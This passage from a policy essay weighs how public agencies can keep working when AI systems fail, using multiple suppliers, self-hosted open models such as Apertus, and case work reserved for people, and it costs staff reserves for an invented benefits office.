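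With several suppliers, an agency has more work connecting systems, getting them approved and coordinating companies. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy also calls for vendors to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). That would keep the choice of models current but give users little time to learn where each one goes wrong. An agency also needs capable procurement staff with enough time to enforce terms such as exit clauses. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the strategy, argues that retirements, buyouts and job cuts are leaving the Pentagon with too few people to oversee these purchases.

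Adding suppliers, like practice, helps only up to a point. Suppose each model is unavailable for five days a year, at unrelated times, and the office's own network fails for another two. With one model, the office is without AI for about seven days a year. A second model reduces that to about two days, almost all of them because of the network, and a third would make hardly any difference. A second model also doesn't help if nobody can judge the output. If two models disagree about whether a claimant is too ill to work, an official has to know which is right, and even if they agree, both may be wrong.

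### A model the state can run itself

In September 2025, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released a language model called Apertus. They published its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and details of how they trained it. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it indefinitely, so no company can withdraw it, raise its price or quietly change it. Federal News Network says a government can also examine such a model for bias. Rystrøm and colleagues note that open models can let public bodies process sensitive data where commercial ones don't, but that public bodies won't necessarily use them.

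A government that runs its own model has to pay for computers, engineers and security, and may get weaker answers than it would from the best commercial models. Using the open model only as a spare would be cheaper, but someone would have to keep it connected and tested. Canada's directive instead requires a department that uses proprietary software in a decision system to receive and keep every released version of it. That is practical for a program that calculates benefits, but a company that sells online access to its best language model would probably refuse to hand over a copy.

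A publicly owned system can still fail, as the fire at the South Korean government's own data centre showed. A second copy in another city would protect against a fire like that, but it wouldn't make up for a shortage of officials who can tell when the model is wrong. No one seems to have published a test of Apertus as a fallback for an essential public service, so the case for using it that way rests mainly on what an open model makes possible.

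### Cases that only people handle

An agency can also reserve some work entirely for people. In Canada, systems at levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the process must include specific points at which people intervene. This reserves the decision for people, but not necessarily the work that leads up to it. An official can comply by reading the AI's recommendation and approving it, which gives them very little practice at doing that work themselves.

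To protect skill, the agency would have to reserve whole cases for officials to decide without AI. The invented office could pick 100 of its 1,000 daily cases at random for this. Those would take 10 officials, and another 45 would clear the remaining 900 with AI, leaving five to spare. The random choice matters because officials who handled only disputed claims would lose practice with ordinary ones. The office could also run the AI on the same 100 cases without showing officials the results, then compare the decisions to learn where the software or the staff tended to make mistakes.

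Claimants might fairly object to a lottery that gives some of them a slower or less accurate decision. Before an official's decision took effect, the office could compare it with the AI's and send any disagreement to a second official, which would meet much of this objection. Reserved cases protect skill and expose faults, but they don't add staff, so the office's capacity without the AI would still be 60%.

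### The case against reserves

Keeping a reserve of officials who may never be needed makes people wait longer now. If the 20 extra officials worked at the same rate with AI in a service with a long backlog, they would clear 400 more cases a day there. Practising without AI can also lengthen waits in a busy office. If 1,150 cases arrived each day, 60 officials using AI all the time would just keep up, but if they did 10% of their work unaided, they would fall 10 cases further behind every day.

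Most failures are also short. Bae and colleagues cite a 20-year analysis of Dutch hospitals that found 39 computer failures serious enough to disrupt emergency care. Of these, 36 ended within hours. A tax office could usually send people home and catch up the next morning. In the invented office, the backlog from a whole day without AI takes two days to clear.

These are good arguments against keeping a large reserve everywhere, but weaker ones against plans and practice, which cost far less than staff. They also apply less to urgent services. Each of those 39 Dutch failures closed an emergency department, where patients couldn't wait until the next day.

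### Deciding which services need one

An agency can estimate how much waiting a reserve of officials would prevent, and at what cost. If the AI stops for 30 working days, the office with 60 officials builds up a backlog of 12,000 cases and needs another 60 days to clear it. Adding up the backlog on each of those 90 days gives about 540,000 days of waiting across all claimants. With 80 officials the total is about 120,000, so the reserve prevents about 420,000 days of waiting. If a stoppage that long happens once in ten years, the office pays £10 million for the reserve over the decade, or about £24 for each day of waiting prevented. If it happens once in fifty years, the cost is about £119 per day.

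Spending £24 to spare someone a day's wait may be good value if they are waiting for their only income, but it would make no sense for a parking permit. The estimate leaves out any good the extra officials do on ordinary days, and it depends heavily on how often long stoppages happen, which nobody knows.

It also treats all the cases in the queue alike, but an office can do better by dealing with urgent cases first. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 daily cases are urgent, such as new claims from people with no money. The 60 officials could clear all 300 without AI and still have time for 300 others. The reserve would then mostly shorten the wait for people whose cases were not urgent, so it would be harder to justify. *When all computers shut down*, an account of a ransomware attack on a hospital, similarly recommends making different decisions for different wards.

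The agency could therefore begin by estimating what share of its work would cause serious harm if delayed for the longest stoppage it thinks likely. It should be able to do at least that share without AI. Simple measures can sometimes reduce the share, such as letting existing payments continue while the system is down, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions said it would when its online services were disrupted in December 2026. The share may be close to zero for parking permits, where a notice on the website would be enough. It is 30% for the invented benefits office, which its 60 officials can handle if they stay in practice. A county that screens reports of child abuse can hardly leave any of them for a month, so it needs enough trained screeners to handle every report on the day it arrives without the risk score.
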